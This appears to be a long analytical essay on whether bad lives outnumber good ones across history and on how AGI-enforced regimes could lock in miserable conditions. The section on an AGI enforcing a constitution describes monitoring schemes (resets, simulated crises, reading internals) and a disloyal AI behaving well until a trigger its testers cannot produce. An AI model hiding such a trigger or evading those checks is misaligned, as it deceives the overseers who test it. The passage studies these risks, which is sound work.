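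A boy who dies of a fever at six may have had six happy years. If only the children who died in their first year had bad lives, good lives outnumber bad ones by about 77 billion to 40 billion, even if we apply the historical first-year death rate of 27% to every birth up to the present. Counting years instead of lives favours happiness more strongly, because the short lives contain so few years. Parfit was inclined to think that happiness had outweighed suffering in the past he knew about. For humans, that view is therefore reasonable, provided that most of those who grew up were happier than not.

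### Farmed animals

Sotala and Gloor's definition refers to people. If we extend it to every creature that can suffer or enjoy life, humans become a small minority. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. At that rate, they kill more land animals every two years than the number of humans ever born, even by the Bureau's estimate. Fish farms probably kill even more animals, with between 78 and 171 billion fish killed in 2019, according to a 2023 estimate by Alison Mood and colleagues.

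Vinding writes in *Underappreciated consequentialist reasons to avoid consuming animal products* that 99% of farmed animals in the United States, and over 90% worldwide, are on factory farms. He argues that people should give up animal products, but the conditions he describes, with animals permanently confined in very small spaces, are well known.

Some of the best evidence on what farming does to animals concerns broilers, the chickens raised for meat. Breeders have selected them for fast growth, which strains their legs. In 2008, Toby Knowles and colleagues reported on 51,000 birds from British flocks. At about 40 days old, close to the age of slaughter, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk. An experiment by Danbury and colleagues in 2000 indicates that lameness hurts. They offered chickens ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed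 than healthy birds did, and the lamest ate the most.

Animal welfare science has concentrated on negative experiences and neglected positive ones, according to a review quoted in a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The evidence that farmed chickens suffer is therefore stronger than the evidence that their suffering outweighs their enjoyment. Even so, a bird that can barely walk and lives in a crowded shed has few chances to enjoy herself, so the balance for most factory-farmed chickens is probably negative. The balance for fish is harder to judge.

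### Ng's argument about wild animals

Wild animals have existed for hundreds of millions of years and vastly outnumber farmed ones, so their welfare, if it counts at all, probably determines whether suffering has outweighed happiness so far. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that suffering must outweigh enjoyment in nature. He based one argument on a mathematical model of evolution and another on the number of animals that die young.

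In the model, enjoyment evolved as a reward for behaviour that helps an animal reproduce, and suffering as a punishment for behaviour that doesn't. A bigger gap between how success and failure feel gives the animal a stronger motive. But feelings use resources, perhaps energy or attention, and each extra unit of resources produces less additional feeling. Ng assumed that this works roughly the same way for enjoyment and suffering. If *f*(*C*) is the amount of feeling produced by using an amount *C* of resources, *f* rises with *C* but gradually flattens out.

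Suppose *n* animals fail for each one that succeeds. Let *C*ₑ be the cost of enjoyment for the successful animal and *C*ₛ the cost of suffering for each failing one. Natural selection then favours the largest *f*(*C*ₑ) + *f*(*C*ₛ) for which *C*ₑ + *nC*ₛ stays within a fixed budget. Because *n* animals bear the cost of suffering, at the maximum an extra unit of cost must produce *n* times as much feeling in a failing animal as in the successful one, or *f*′(*C*ₛ) = *nf*′(*C*ₑ). Since the curve flattens as cost rises, each failing animal suffers less than the successful one enjoys. But there are *n* failing animals, and Ng concluded that their combined suffering, *nf*(*C*ₛ), must be greater than the successful animal's enjoyment, *f*(*C*ₑ).

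Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that this last step was an error. If we replace *n* with *f*′(*C*ₛ)/*f*′(*C*ₑ), suffering exceeds enjoyment only when *f*(*C*ₛ)*f*′(*C*ₛ) exceeds *f*(*C*ₑ)*f*′(*C*ₑ). The product of *f* and its slope is half the slope of *f*², so suffering is sure to dominate if *f*² flattens out, but a flattening *f* is not enough to guarantee this.

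Three curves that all flatten show how much this matters. Let eight animals fail for each one that succeeds.

| Feeling produced by cost *C* | Enjoyment of the successful animal, compared with the suffering of one failing animal | Which is greater in total |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth root of *C* | 2 times as much | Suffering, by 4 to 1 |
| Square root of *C* | 8 times as much | Neither |
| *C* to the power of ¾ | 512 times as much | Enjoyment, by 64 to 1 |

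Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve, partly because reported happiness rises with the logarithm of income. Groff called this choice very speculative in a talk with the same title as the paper. Under this curve, either enjoyment or suffering can still be greater. With nine failures for each success and a budget of 1.2 units per animal (in units where the feeling is ln(*C* + 1)), the successful animal enjoys 2.4 and the other nine suffer about 0.2 each, or 1.8 in total. If the budget is 2 units, enjoyment rises to 2.7, but total suffering rises to 4.6. Groff and Ng took this to suggest that the balance may lean towards suffering in species with more intense experiences. They also found that a higher failure rate can raise or lower average welfare.

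The correction removes an argument for pessimism but doesn't support optimism. Groff said that the model leaves us completely uncertain. In her reply to his talk, Michelle Graham, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, doubted that selection could tune feelings so precisely. She pointed out that evolution has to work with inherited bodies, which is why humans have a spine poorly suited to walking upright. She also noted that most ants never reproduce, so it is far from clear that failing to reproduce makes an ant's life bad.

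### A thousand young

Ng's argument from early death doesn't depend on the model. In a stable population, a pair of animals leaves on average two offspring that survive to breed, however many it produces. Many fish, frogs and insects produce hundreds or thousands of offspring, nearly all of which die young.

Whether suffering outweighs happiness can depend on whether we count lives or days. For example, a pair of animals might have 1,000 young, of which 998 die after one bad day and two live for 1,000 good days each. Counting lives gives 2 good and 998 bad, a balance of −996. Counting days gives 2,000 good and 998 bad, a balance of +1,002, if a bad day is as bad as a good day is good.

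The positive total is sensitive to its assumptions. Starving or being eaten could easily be more intense than an ordinary good day, and if the bad day is just over twice as intense, the total becomes negative. The total also depends on where the zero point is set. If a good day is worth +1 and a bad day −1, raising the zero point by 0.4 makes them worth +0.6 and −1.4, and the total falls from +1,002 to about −197. The total would be higher if the young feel well until a predator kills them in the last hour of the day, because their suffering would then add up to only about 42 days.

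Walter Veit and Heather Browning have challenged the gloomy view of nature. In *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals* (2021), they criticised Ng's models but agreed with him that scientists should study welfare in the wild. Wild Animal Initiative, in *Core Concepts*, credits them with several arguments that wild animals might have good lives on balance, and treats these as a reason to collect more data. Such arguments could apply to the example above, since some of the young may die before they can feel anything, some deaths are quick, and the survivors may enjoy much of what they do every day, such as eating, exploring and resting in the sun.

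These possibilities do much more to support the claim that total happiness exceeds total suffering than the claim that good lives outnumber bad ones. Even if only three of the 998 young that die can suffer, and the others feel nothing, bad lives still outnumber good ones three to two. For good lives to outnumber bad ones, nearly all of the young that die must either feel nothing or have lives that are good despite being short. That might be true of fish that die as eggs or newly hatched larvae, but it is harder to believe of nestlings that starve.

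The question of which animals are sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or pain, matters most for insects because there are so many of them. The Smithsonian Institution estimates that about 10 quintillion are alive at any time, or some 85 million for every human ever born by the Bureau's estimate. Wild Animal Initiative's *The scope of wild animal welfare science* treats research on most invertebrates as much less tractable than research on other animals, despite their numbers. If insects are sentient, they dominate any count that weights each life equally, and most of them die young. Giving less weight to animals with less intense experiences would reduce insects' share of the total, but nobody knows by how much.

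Humans have probably spent more time happy than suffering, and the balance is close only if we assume that dying in childhood makes a life bad. If we include wild animals, most lives have probably been bad for as long as sentient animals have produced far more young than could survive. We don't know whether total suffering has also been greater than total happiness, and better measurements of animal pain and pleasure would settle this only for people who already agree on how much each should count.

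## What it takes for the total to stay negative

Future people could still change the overall balance of good and bad lives, whatever it has been so far, because they may far outnumber everyone who has ever lived. Sotala and Gloor described a world where this never happens because bad conditions are locked in. Researchers have defined lock-in in several ways, and not all of the definitions fit the worlds Sotala and Gloor had in mind.

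### Four definitions of lock-in

Imagine a ruler who controls every army on Earth and will live for a million years. Most of her subjects are miserable. She could end their misery with a single order, but she never will. Their misery lasts as long as it would if nobody could end it, so a useful definition of lock-in should cover her reign.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) says that losing humanity's potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He describes lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". The ruler's world meets this definition if we consider only her subjects, who can change nothing, but not if we include the ruler, who can change everything. *Value lock-in*, a reference page on the effective altruism site EA Forum, raises the same difficulty by defining value lock-in as a state in which the values that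 determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, rejects Ord's definition for this reason. The paper adds that the definition is especially hard to apply to beings created to dislike certain changes. If an AI has the technical means to rewrite its own goals but was built with an aversion to doing so, it is unclear whether it can't change them or merely won't.

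Riedel's earlier *Value lock-in notes* (2021) ties lock-in to a singleton. If a single AI is in charge of the world and its values never change, those values are locked in. This definition also covers the human ruler's reign if we put her in the AI's place. But it leaves out worlds that nobody rules alone, such as one where two empires each keep half the planet in misery and neither can conquer the other.

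Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by uncertainty instead. Before a lock-in event, it is notably uncertain how some important feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Afterwards, far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an extremely well-informed observer, who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still can't predict things like the weather or the DNA of future people. Such an observer would expect the ruler never to give the order, so her subjects' misery became locked in when she took power, provided someone kinder might have won. Finnveden et al. admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current ideas about society from the settled views of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind but probably won't.

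William MacAskill considers their definition the best available, but he finds "lock-in" an awkward term. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he says the term suggests a state nobody can leave, although in some of the central cases powerful people could change course and don't. He also notes that the definition gives no exact threshold for "notable" uncertainty. He prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence, which requires that an effect could easily have failed to occur, that we should expect it to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that it should change how valuable we expect even the very distant future to be. The ruler's reign meets all three conditions if she came to power by narrowly winning a war.

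Now suppose that everyone who might have won the war would have ruled just as she does. Her subjects are as miserable as before, but her victory doesn't meet MacAskill's first condition, and it removes none of the uncertainty that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. A history can therefore have more bad lives than good ones without any lock-in event, if it was heading that way from the start. The two definitions identify moments when history could have gone differently, which is what someone who hopes to intervene needs to know, while Sotala and Gloor's category depends only on how the lives go.

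### Regimes, values and the sign of the total

A regime, a set of values, and the sign of the total over all lives can each be locked in while the others change.

MacAskill gives the example of the United States or China becoming the world's dominant power after the creation of superintelligence. He would expect the form of government to change dramatically over time in either case, but which country won might still affect how good the future is. In a darker version, the world's economy runs on the labour of digital minds that suffer. A monarchy could give way to a republic and the republic to a federation, while the official morality moves from piety to patriotism, without anyone helping the workers. Most lives would still be bad, even though the regime and most of the values had changed. Indifference to the workers persists in this example, but even that isn't essential. A later government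 might pity them but keep them working for fear that a rival would overtake it.

The total can also turn positive while the law and the rulers' values stay the same. Suppose a constitution that nobody ever amends keeps 10 billion people in miserable servitude, while 5 billion citizens live happily. If each happy life offsets one miserable life, the balance in each generation is −5 billion. If the citizens settle other planets and their number grows to 50 billion, the balance becomes +40 billion, and after enough generations the total over all lives is positive.

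The total is locked in as negative once the remaining lives, even if happy, are very unlikely to make up the deficit.

### Escape that is unlikely but possible

Bostrom's definition of existential risk requires a permanent loss of potential. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) examines that condition using two imaginary totalitarian regimes. Nobody can escape from the first regime, which lasts thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Most of the damage was done when the regime took over, and Bostrom's definition rightly places the catastrophe there. The second regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If humanity does escape and recover, the loss wasn't permanent, so the regime's rise doesn't meet the definition, but excluding it would leave out just the kind of event that concerns people who worry about existential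 risk.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. If a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 0, and the chance of escape is 10%, then the regime's rise reduces expected value from 100 to 10. If escape later becomes impossible, expected value drops to 0, which they count as a second catastrophe. An escape would instead raise it from 10 to 100, a gain they call an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

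The definition needs some adjustment for futures with negative value. If most lives under the regime are miserable and a future under it is worth −100, the regime's rise reduces expected value from 100 to −80, and the end of hope reduces it to −100. The second drop is twice as large as before, but we can't call it a fraction of the remaining value because no positive value remains.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that on the best understanding of "potential", losing potential is the same as losing expected value. She also distinguishes judging an event by its expected results from judging it by its actual ones. People living just after a totalitarian takeover may have every reason to think it permanent, but they can't be certain, and if the dictatorship soon falls, the actual loss may be small. Pan-generational net suffering depends on actual results. Someone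 living halfway through a terrible history can know that bad lives have outnumbered good ones so far, but lock-in makes it only probable that this will still be true at the end.

### How long a bad age lasts

Suppose a bad regime has a constant chance *h* of ending each year. Its expected duration is 1/*h* years. The probability that it lasts at least *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, which is close to e^(−*hT*) when *h* is small. For the regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, *hT* must be about 0.69, so *h* must be about 7 in 10 million.

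| Yearly chance of escape | Expected duration | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 37% |
| 7 in 10 million | 1.4 million years | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million years | 90% |

Hitler's regime was meant to last a thousand years and lasted 12. A regime in the second row is far more durable, with a 99.9% chance of surviving any given century, but it still almost certainly falls within a million years.

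The chance of escape might not stay constant, however. MacAskill describes a world government that can expect to hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, uses those to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the government has about a 17% chance of completing 17 stages, by which time it has ruled for 1.3 million years. With a constant 10% risk of falling each decade, its chance of lasting that long would be practically zero. If the risk of failure also halves at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that the government never falls is about 81%.

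We may also be unsure what *h* is. Suppose a new regime is equally likely to be fragile, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each year, or robust, with a 1 in 100 million chance. Its chance of lasting a million years is almost 50%, because a robust regime is 99% likely to last that long. Putting the average *h*, about 1 in 2,000, into the formula would give a chance close to zero.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make very long-term stability feasible. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth if it gave up growth and new technology. Leaving aside interference by aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. These claims are about what a civilisation could do if it tried, not how likely it is to try.

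They also argue that if a society has a fixed probability each year of entering a stable state, it will probably enter one eventually. This is no reason to expect the state to be bad. If stable states last forever, the chance of ending up in a bad one depends on how often bad states arise compared with good ones. If societies can leave such states and enter others, how long each state lasts matters too. A bad state that arises a tenth as often as a good one, but lasts 100 times as long, will take up ten times as many years in the long run.

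### How much happiness would make up for it

A bad age of a million years, with 10 billion people alive at any time and each year of life worth −1, leaves a deficit of 10^16. A later population of a trillion, with each year of life worth +1, would make up for it in 10,000 years, or 1% of the length of the bad age. (Counting lives instead of years of life gives the same answer if people live equally long in both ages.) Recovery is slower if the later age is only slightly good. If 51% of the trillion are happy (+1) and 49% are miserable (−1), the average year of life is worth +0.02, and making up the deficit takes 500,000 years.

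Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 digital minds. If all of them were happy, they would make up for the million-year deficit in about three hundredths of a second.

By the same arithmetic, a long happy era may not outweigh a shorter miserable one. A million happy years for 10 billion people would only just make up for 10,000 miserable years for a trillion. The era with the most life in it therefore tends to decide the sign of the total, even if it is short. A lock-in that lasts 10,000 years can make the total negative if it covers that era, while one that lasts a million years may not if a much larger and happier population comes later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count value lock-in even if it ends early, for example when a civilisation meets aliens after a billion years, as long as it lasts for millions of years and substantially affects the value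 of the long-run future.

The kind of stability the authors are most confident about, a stagnant civilisation confined to Earth, is also among the easiest to outweigh. Such a civilisation might stay miserable for millions of years, but it would have few people compared with one spread across many stars. If it eventually escaped and expanded, its miserable period could become a small part of the total. But the authors point out that a civilisation that halts technological progress too early may be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. In that case its small deficit would leave the total permanently negative, unless happier lives in the past were enough to cancel it.

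### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting pan-generational net suffering can be set out as follows:

1. Far more people will live in the future than have lived so far.
2. Conditions will arise in which most lives are bad.
3. Those conditions will last through the era in which most people live.
4. No larger balance of good lives will exist elsewhere or at another time.

If all four premises are true, bad lives will outnumber good ones across history. The risk is the probability that all four are true, so someone can take it seriously without believing any of them. If the first, third and fourth each had a 50% chance of being true, given the premises before them, the risk would be one eighth of the probability of the second given the first.

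The first premise is plausible if humanity survives and spreads into space, but a smaller future might not outweigh a happy past. Work on lock-in gives some support to the third premise, although the methods that could preserve bad conditions could also preserve good ones.

The argument needs the fourth, though it may look redundant. Suppose 60% of all the people who ever live do so under the bad conditions, and 60% of those people have bad lives. If everyone else is happy, only 36% of all lives are bad and the majority are good. Civilisations spread over many star systems might produce a mixture like this, with misery in some places and happiness in others.

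On its face, the second premise is the weakest. DiGiovanni writes that cultural, evolutionary and technological forces could give many future beings lives dominated by severe suffering. That would be enough for an s-risk, but this premise requires most lives to be bad. Greaves lists a permanent totalitarian regime under which most future people have very low welfare as a possible existential catastrophe, but very low welfare can still be above zero. People with power usually try to make at least their own lives go well. For most lives to be bad, the powerful would have to be greatly outnumbered by beings whose suffering they ignored or wanted, or be trapped in misery themselves. Factory farming shows that a powerful minority can be outnumbered in this way, at least if animals count.

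### Dystopias that nobody, a few or most people want

Ord uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" for a world in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form, "with little or no value". He classifies these worlds by how many of their inhabitants want them. Not all of them are worlds of net suffering. According to the EA Forum's page on dystopias, a classical utilitarian might even call it a dystopia if everyone lived forever like the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because the future could have been so much better.

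The blogger Scott Alexander has described how a dystopia that nobody wants could survive. His imaginary society has two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and if anyone breaks either rule, everyone else must unite to kill that person. Each citizen obeys because disobeying alone means death, and each helps to kill rebels because refusing breaks the second rule. They could all be free if they stopped together. The shocks take up a third of the day, so whether these lives are bad on balance depends on how bad the shocks are compared with how good the other sixteen hours are. Riedel's definition of lock-in excludes this society because it has no singleton, and Ord's is hard to apply because change is impossible for any citizen alone but easy for all of them together.

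The most familiar kind of dystopia is one that a few people impose on everyone else. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard fictional example, and the EA Forum page suggests North Korea as a real, local one. The ruler who never gives the order is another example.

The usual example of a dystopia that most people want is Bostrom's economy of unconscious machines, where the total is zero even if the machines insist that their lives are worth living. The total can be negative if the wishes of those who suffer aren't counted. For example, happy citizens might want a world that also contains suffering digital workers. Most people want this world if we ask only the citizens, but if we also ask the workers, it is a world that a few impose on the rest. MacAskill adds that a future dictator may be able to design subjects who endorse his rule. This could make an imposed dystopia popular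 without improving anyone's life.

Lock-in is chosen when a few people or most people want the resulting world, and unchosen in cases like Alexander's. But those who choose it may not want the suffering. A government might fix its constitution forever because it believes the constitution is just, and leave most of the population miserable as a side effect.

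## Lock-in that someone chooses

Many rulers have wanted their order to last forever, and so far all of them have failed. The economist Bryan Caplan examined why in a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* about totalitarianism, in which a government tries to control nearly everything its subjects do and think. The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Military defeat ended Hitler's, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. In *What the Future Holds*, a post with highlights from the chapter, Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or the world was lucky. If it was luck, future totalitarians could learn from these failures and rule for much longer.

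### Why regimes have fallen

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that have brought governments down: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion. They argue that all four could matter much less once artificial general intelligence (AGI) is invented, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

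Foreign powers can topple a government by invading, as the Spanish and their native allies did to the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. They can also do it by example. Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because there would be no foreign countries. No world government has ever existed, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that the technology to run one is recent, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence about the future.

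Caplan considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, because a dead leader's successor may not share his zeal. A regime could try to raise more faithful successors by shielding them from outside ideas, but it would then fall dangerously behind its freer rivals. He concluded that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government. On the website Econlib (2008), he put the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years and then lasts at least a thousand more at 5%, though he admitted that this involved guesswork.

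The researcher Anders Sandberg used a statistical model based on records of political leaders to estimate how much ageing limits dictators' time in power. He found that without ageing, the average dictator would rule only about four years longer than the average of roughly 12. Few dictators die of old age in office. Most are removed by ambitious people around them, and those rivals wouldn't age either.

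Sandberg's estimate concerns how long one person holds office, while Caplan was interested in what happens to a regime's ideology when the person changes, so the estimate doesn't refute Caplan. An average also hides rare cases. If one ageless dictator in fifty ruled for a thousand years and the others for 16, the average reign would be about 36 years, but nobody could predict that from the records of mortal dictators. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Better medicine or better methods of holding on to power may explain the rise.

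New technology can change which values prosper. Farming brought large groups of people together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These upheavals would stop once a civilisation had invented every major technology. They might stop sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could let a weaker group overtake it.

Rebels usually need soldiers or police to join a coup or stand aside while it happens. If the regime replaced its soldiers and police with machines that obeyed it, rebels would lose that help. They could still act alone, but they would have little chance against a far stronger regime.

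Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, adds that past governments could see and control little of what happened in their countries. He imagines a society of digital people in a virtual world. Whoever controlled the server could watch everything in that world and program it to reset whenever some key feature changed.

### An AGI that enforces a constitution

Suppose one country dominates all the others and wants its constitution to last forever. The constitution might be the one imagined earlier, which keeps 10 billion people in miserable servitude. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill sketches what such a country could do. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution and gives it authority over the army and the police. It stores copies of the AGI in many places. From time to time it reloads the original and uses it to check that the working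 systems still have their initial goals. The argument that this would work comes mostly from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman.

A written text preserves its writers' wishes poorly. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology, but a stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation of a founder's brain, or an AGI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders. The founders could preserve almost any goal in this way, from making every decision democratically to doing whatever a particular family would have wanted.

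The stored mind must then survive undamaged. A computer can keep several copies of each binary digit and use the value that most copies share. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of 11 is wrong about once in 2 billion. Engineers have more efficient codes than simple copying, but these also work by storing extra digits. To guard against mistakes in calculation, several machines can perform each step and pass on the most common answer. The number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as many machines per step as one of a million.

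This arithmetic assumes that errors affect each copy independently. A meteorite that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the regime would also spread copies around the world and replace any that it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Ord has estimated the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century. At that rate, a civilisation as vulnerable as ours would have about a 37% chance of surviving for a million years. A civilisation of machines would be less vulnerable. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust blocks sunlight and kills plants, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

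The regime also needs an AGI that really has the constitution as its goal, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a dominant regime would face an easier version of this problem than AI developers do now. Human-level AI would be enough, and the regime could use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid competing systems. It might also accept an AGI with values close to its own, because future generations of humans might depart from those values even further.

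An AGI that starts with the right goals may not keep them. Error correction protects a stored mind from damage, but a mind that runs a country has to learn, and learning might change its values. The main proposed remedy is to consult the original mind. When a hard case comes up, the regime starts several fresh copies of it, describes the case to each in a different way, and lets them compare conclusions. MacAskill likens this to a Supreme Court that could conjure the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. Between hard cases, the regime can reset its working systems often, test them in simulated crises, and have less experienced copies supervise the ones that have learned most.

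These tests could miss a disloyal system. An AI could behave well until it met a signal that its testers had no way of producing, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Supervisors might catch it by reading its internal computations, though it is uncertain how readable future AI systems will be. A regime that feared drift above everything else could forbid philosophy, or halt all technological and social change so that no unforeseen case ever arose. (Some of these methods would be cruel to any mind that could suffer, but an unscrupulous government might use them anyway.)

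In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that immortality would do much to stabilise values. He says that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly, and that software doesn't die either, but it changes and decays. His examples show that a long life isn't enough to keep values stable. They are less convincing for a regime that checks itself against its founders, which no city or nation has ever been able to do. Hanson also doubts that an AGI's values would sit in a separate part of its mind, where learning couldn't affect them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman share some of that doubt and concede that they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

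Because loyal machines would do all essential work, strikes would achieve nothing, and opponents could harm the regime only by actively working against it. The regime would need to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or escaping into unclaimed parts of space. It might not need to censor them, because the machines would stay loyal whatever the public thought. People could even keep the vote if the constitution allowed it.

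In the extreme case, the regime could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that was probably similar to or greater than a human brain's. Watching 8 billion people around the clock at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computation has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade, and three more decades at that pace would cut the annual cost to about $3 trillion.

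### How long it could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid, but they are less certain about alignment and drift. They are more confident about stability for millions of years on Earth than for a trillion years, partly because a regime could avoid drift over the shorter span by letting nothing change. Even for a trillion years, leaving aliens aside, they say their arguments fairly robustly support at least a 20% chance that stability is feasible. They don't argue that anyone will attempt it, and they acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution that its founders couldn't later change.

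Aliens could end the regime if they were already stronger when it met them. Hanson expects competition from them in roughly a billion years, so he objects to the word "forever". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also expect any meeting to be billions of years away, even on assumptions that make aliens common. A civilisation that filled many star systems for a billion years would contain vastly more lives than all of history so far. If most of those lives were bad, aliens would probably arrive too late to prevent a huge excess of suffering over happiness.

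Careful reflection might also lead everyone to the same values. This could happen if there are moral facts that any careful thinker would discover, or if civilisations that never meet still have reason to cooperate, as a theory called Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds proposes. Cruel and kind founders would then reach the same values, provided that both kept reflecting. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that their claim would in that case hold only for institutions that refused to do some kinds of philosophy. Such institutions are the ones to worry about, because a regime that is afraid of changing its values has a motive to ban the reflection that would improve them.

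### Other ways to make values last

MacAskill describes several developments that could fix values or power in place for a very long time, with or without a formal constitution.

One is immortality. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Stalin would have needed no successor and faced no disloyal generals. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that copies of one human brain might come into conflict, because each would care about its own happiness.

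People who choose to die could still pass on their values by designing their successors. According to MacAskill, most future beings will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose the systems' preferences. A ruler whose subjects were designed so that they would never rebel wouldn't need to spy on them. A free society could also freeze its values by designing its successors. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, well-meaning parents who could choose their children's values might end it.

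People may also learn to modify their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind. A man who gives himself the desire to obey his teacher, and the desire to keep that desire, will not want to undo the change. Moderates might do something similar under social pressure, for instance to prove that they could never become racists. This matters most for people who will hold power for a very long time.

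If a few people gained control of the whole world, competition would no longer force them to change. They might still give up power or improve their values, but MacAskill thinks a dictator is less likely to reflect well, because nobody can make him respond to opposing arguments. The people who win such power are also more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. Even an elected world government would have no rivals to learn from or lose to.

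Power could also stay fixed while many groups share it. If defending territory were much easier than attacking it, each group could keep what it started with indefinitely. Such periods have so far ended because attackers found ways past castles and trenches, but MacAskill suggests that defenders of star systems might keep their advantage. He estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all other galaxies. If early settlers could keep what they claimed, a brief race might determine who owned most of the universe's resources. An owner could then let misery continue in its territory for as long as it liked, and kinder neighbours couldn't stop it by force.

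Karnofsky is more hesitant than MacAskill about lock-in. He calls his own discussion of it hand-wavy and one of the less developed parts of his writing on AI. His main reservation is that competition between societies might still cause change after ageing, disorder and natural disasters no longer do. A government with total control at home can still come under attack from abroad. He sees three ways this competition might end. The first country to develop very advanced AI could get the equivalent of several centuries ahead of the rest within months, the great powers could divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space could prove easy to defend.

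Hanson is even more sceptical about a takeover. He can easily imagine immortals competing in a world that nobody controls. He thinks MacAskill offers only one scenario in which a single power could impose its values everywhere, an extremely fast jump in one AI's ability, and he considers that jump unlikely. His objection applies less to territories that are easy to defend, since those can last without anyone taking over the world.

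### Lock-in escape velocity

A government can lock in its rule permanently even if its leaders only ever plan for the next period. It can do this by reaching what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, where a short hold on power lets it secure a longer one. Its leaders might also lock in more over time, first making sure they stay in office and only later fixing particular laws. Similarly, the whole world might agree on a few minimal moral rules and add to them until little was left to decide.

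Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain that lock-in is easier when it is gradual, because the regime can spread the work over centuries and wait for better technology. Leaders who are unsure of their own values can also put off deciding what to make permanent. Lock-in may then have no exact date. MacAskill adds that the point of no return could come before anyone has the tools for permanent control. He thinks the American founders, who wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted for over two centuries, may turn out to be an example. If the United States builds superintelligence first, and AGI then enforces institutions based on those values, the founders will have shaped the far future without knowing that such machines were possible.

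He expects people to try to bring about lock-in because they have often tried before. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism was gone from Europe. But many attempts fail. Mary I burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, and within a few years her successor, Elizabeth I, had outlawed the Mass. AGI might let a ruler like Mary outlast anyone who would reverse her policies. It would also give moderate leaders a motive to entrench themselves. If AI compressed decades of wars and inventions into a few years, leaders might have to make the world much more stable just to stay in office for a normal lifetime. Once they had set up the surveillance and enforcement to do that, extending their rule might take little extra effort.

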